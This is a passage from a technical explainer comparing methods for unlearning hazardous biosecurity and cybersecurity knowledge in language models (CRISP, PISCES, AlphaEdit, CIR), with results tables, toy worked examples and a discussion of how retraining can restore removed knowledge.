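| Model and target | Method | Hazardous questions | Related knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
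| Llama, biosecurity | Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemma, biosecurity | Original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama, cybersecurity | Original | 41.0% | 54.0% | 61.2% |
| | RMU | 33.7% | 55.0% | 61.2% |
| | CRISP | 29.4% | 53.0% | 58.9% |

CRISP kept about six points more biology knowledge than RMU in both models. It had no clear advantage on cybersecurity. When Ashuach and colleagues plotted all 200 settings they had tried for each method, the two had similar trade-offs in both models.

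Models unlearned with CRISP also wrote more fluently about biology than those unlearned with RMU, but CRISP's loss includes a term for fluent text on the target subject, which RMU's does not. The comparison includes no run with randomly chosen features. Ashuach and colleagues report no relearning test either, and describe resistance to extraction as an open question.

### Rewriting the value vectors

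PISCES removes a concept without any training. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, apply the autoencoder to the value vectors themselves. This is possible because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs can also decompose the vectors:

1. They use the logit lens to turn each feature into a list of tokens, and pick features whose tokens match the concept. A person checks the result. For Greek culture, they kept a feature for "Greek" and "Greece" and rejected one that mixed Greece with Italians and Egyptians.
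2. They measure how much of each chosen feature every value vector contains.
3. They select the vectors that contain at least a share τ of the largest amount in any vector.
4. In those vectors, they replace the amount with −μ times the largest amount, then convert the result back into a vector.

In the two-neuron example, a value vector with two units of smallpox and one of chess is (2, 1). If two units is the largest amount and μ is 4, the edit changes the smallpox part to −8 units and leaves the chess part at one unit, so the vector becomes (−4, −7).

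The researchers removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. They then retrained each model on text about the concept, leaving out sentences that might contain the test answers. All scores are percentages of the original model's performance.

| Model | Method | Concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
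| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU were practically tied until retraining, which restored nearly all the knowledge RMU had removed. PISCES did better, but accuracy on the removed knowledge still rose from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original level. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining as well as PISCES did, perhaps because MEMIT had damaged the model too badly for it to learn well.

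Gur-Arieh and colleagues tuned RMU's steering strength and retain weight but don't report searching over its layers. They also didn't try editing the same number of value vectors along random features, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from the choice of direction and how much from making large negative edits.

### Leaving preserved knowledge alone

AlphaEdit, the successor to MEMIT in the table, looks for directions that preserved facts don't use and confines its edits to them. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of the facts to preserve. As *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) explains, the method computes a matrix P that projects onto the null space of those keys, so that P K₀ = 0. It then replaces an edit Δ to the MLP's second matrix W with ΔP:

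(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀ + Δ(P K₀) = W K₀

The MLP's output for every preserved key therefore stays exactly the same. If (0.8, −0.6) is a preserved key and the edit targets the key (1, 0), the edit can use only the part of the target key perpendicular to the preserved key, (0.36, 0.48). If a second preserved key pointed in any other direction, no edit would be possible in a two-dimensional layer. Real models have many more facts to preserve than dimensions, so in practice the projection has to ignore directions in which the preserved keys have only small components, and the outputs for those keys stay only approximately the same.

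Fang et al. (2025) report in *AlphaEdit* that the projection improved most of the editing methods they tested by an average of 36.7%. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) turns editing into unlearning by making "I don't know" the new answer. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes AlphaEdit as an effective baseline, particularly for knowledge from pretraining.

AlphaEdit did much worse in the PISCES comparison. It left almost three quarters of the target knowledge in Llama, and in Gemma it cut the MMLU score almost in half, which is the kind of damage the projection should prevent. One likely reason is that the method computes P once, from a fixed sample of facts, so it doesn't protect knowledge outside that sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that removing a whole concept this way requires listing every relation in which it appears.

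### Removing what facts have in common

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) filter the update instead of choosing features to suppress. For one token, the update to a weight matrix is proportional to g aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. When a different activation b enters the matrix, the update changes the output in proportion to a · b.

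Most of the target fact's activation, a, may be common to many texts. Suppose a = m + s, where m is the common part, with length 3, and s is specific to the fact, with length 1. A harmless fact has the activation b = m + t, and m, s and t are perpendicular. Then a · a = 10 and a · b = 9, so an update that uses all of a moves the harmless output 90% as far as the target output. If the update uses only s, the harmless output doesn't move, because s · b = 0, but each step moves the target output only a tenth as far as before, because s · a = 1.

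Sondej and Yang found a similar overlap in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it disrupted the fact about Paris. They used the update for Italy's capital to predict which parts of the Paris update would do damage. Removing whole rows and columns of the update, instead of single weights, cut the ratio of damage to useful forgetting from 33% to 5%. This is only one example, but it directly compares choosing weights with choosing coordinates of the activations and gradients.

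CIR goes further and removes directions that combine several of those coordinates. It subtracts the mean and 24 principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) from the activations, subtracts the mean and 36 components from the gradients, and computes the update from what is left. Sondej and Yang paired it with a loss they call MLP breaking, which reduces the dot product between each MLP's output on forget-set text and its original output.

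They stopped CIR as soon as its loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed a 3% rise for the baselines. They report that after they retrained Llama-3.1-8B on other facts about the same subject, CIR's reduction in WMDP accuracy was 80 times the best baseline's for biosecurity and 30 times for cybersecurity. An 80-fold gap is possible only if the baselines' lasting reduction was about one percentage point or less, so it mostly reflects how little they achieved. The baselines were gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the residual stream away from its original direction. They did not compare CIR with RMU.

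*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* supplies that comparison, again on Llama-3.1-8B. The original MMLU score was 65.1%.

| Target | Loss | MMLU | Target accuracy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| | RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| | MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| | MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
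| Biosecurity | RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| | RMU with CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| | MLP breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| | MLP breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |

With RMU's loss, CIR prevented most of the damage to general knowledge but made forgetting only slightly more durable. With MLP breaking, it both prevented most of the damage and made forgetting more durable. On a third target, the dates of historical events, however, CIR with RMU's loss left MMLU accuracy about the same but lowered accuracy after retraining from 64.3% to 37.4%.

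The same researchers offer an explanation for the gain in durability. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction k as approximately

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cT is 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change along a direction with variance 1, but only 3% along a direction with variance 0.01. An attacker's text shares the high-variance directions with the forget set, so it repairs those first.

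Their addition to CIR removes the dominant directions from the representations before computing the loss, and they compared it with removing the same number of random directions. Removing the dominant directions lowered cybersecurity accuracy after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%, while removing random ones left it at 37.6%. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 29.7% to 26.4% with the dominant directions removed and stayed at 29.7% with random ones removed. Choosing the dominant directions instead of random ones therefore lowered accuracy by three to six points, with almost no change in MMLU.

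### How much searching is left?

CRISP still needs a fairly large search. Ashuach and colleagues tried two sets of layers for suppressing features, five values of k, five strengths, three adapter sizes and a range of learning rates. The best k was 10, 30 or 50, depending on the model and topic. They trained weights only in layers 3 to 9, a range based on earlier work, so CRISP has much the same early-layer default as RMU.

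PISCES picks value vectors from all layers automatically. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100 combinations of μ and τ for each concept, and someone has to check the features by hand. For AlphaEdit, they fixed the layers in advance and searched over the other settings.

CIR is less sensitive to the number of directions, since results hardly changed between 12 and 48 components, but the choice of layers still matters. Sondej and Yang applied the Circuit Breakers loss to five different bands of layers, and cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was between 55% and 57% for all of them. When they used CIR and MLP breaking instead, accuracy ranged from 37.4% for layers 6 to 12 to 48.2% for layers 18 to 24. Better directions made the choice of layers more important, probably because almost none of the unlearning from the Circuit Breakers loss survived retraining, whichever layers they edited.

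### What an autoencoder can miss

CRISP and PISCES can remove only what the autoencoder has captured as a feature. PISCES worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, and less well for uranium, which did not. Across the eleven concepts, the better the features matched the concept, the less knowledge of it remained in the model (a correlation of −0.72). Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that PISCES could use any tool that separates a vector into meaningful parts, but they tested it only with sparse autoencoders. They also acknowledge that the logit lens's weakness in early layers limits PISCES.

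An autoencoder can also describe an activation wrongly. In the two-neuron example, one unit each of smallpox and chess add up to (1.4, 0.2), but so do 1.25 units of vaccines and 0.25 of smallpox. Training favors the second description because its total is smaller, 1.5 units instead of 2. Suppressing the smallpox feature would then miss most of the smallpox.

Some of CRISP's features are hard to interpret. In Gemma, it selected as hazardous one feature labelled as being about flowers and another labelled as being about financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues found that the flower feature also responds to text on viral replication, and the financial crisis feature to text on poisoning and terrorism. They suggest that the features mix several concepts or that the automatic labels are incomplete. CRISP's retain loss gives some protection because it penalises changes on harmless text, even when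 a selected feature is active there.

Knowledge can remain in a model even when the feature for it is inactive. Suppose a feature activates only when an activation's component along its direction exceeds 0.5. If training reduces that component from 2.4 to 0.4, the feature's value in the autoencoder is zero, but later layers or a probe can still use the remaining sixth of the signal. PISCES changes the stored vectors themselves, but much of the knowledge still returned after retraining.

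CIR needs no autoencoder, but it assumes that common representations are irrelevant to what is being unlearned. Sondej and Yang consider this reasonable for facts but doubtful for tendencies such as deception, which may depend on representations that appear in all kinds of text. Specific updates can also be too narrow. In their test with the French capital, the effect of the English update was only 16% as strong on the same sentence in Russian and 4% as strong in Portuguese, so a developer may have to unlearn a fact in several languages.

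### Permanent edits and switches

All four methods change the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders can also work as a switch while the model runs, as in experiments by Farrell, Lau and Conmy in 2024. At each token, extra code reads the activation a of an unwanted feature and forces it to a negative value −c by adding

(−c − a) d

to the residual stream, where d is the feature's direction. The weights stay as they were, so anyone who has them can delete the extra code and recover the original model. Running the autoencoder also makes every answer more expensive, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of steering makes text less coherent.

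An intervention that can be switched off may be enough for a model that users reach only through a company's servers, and the company could switch it off for a vaccine laboratory. An openly released model needs a permanent edit. CRISP's edit becomes permanent only when the developer merges the LoRA adapters into the model's weights, because users who receive the adapters as a separate file can leave them out.
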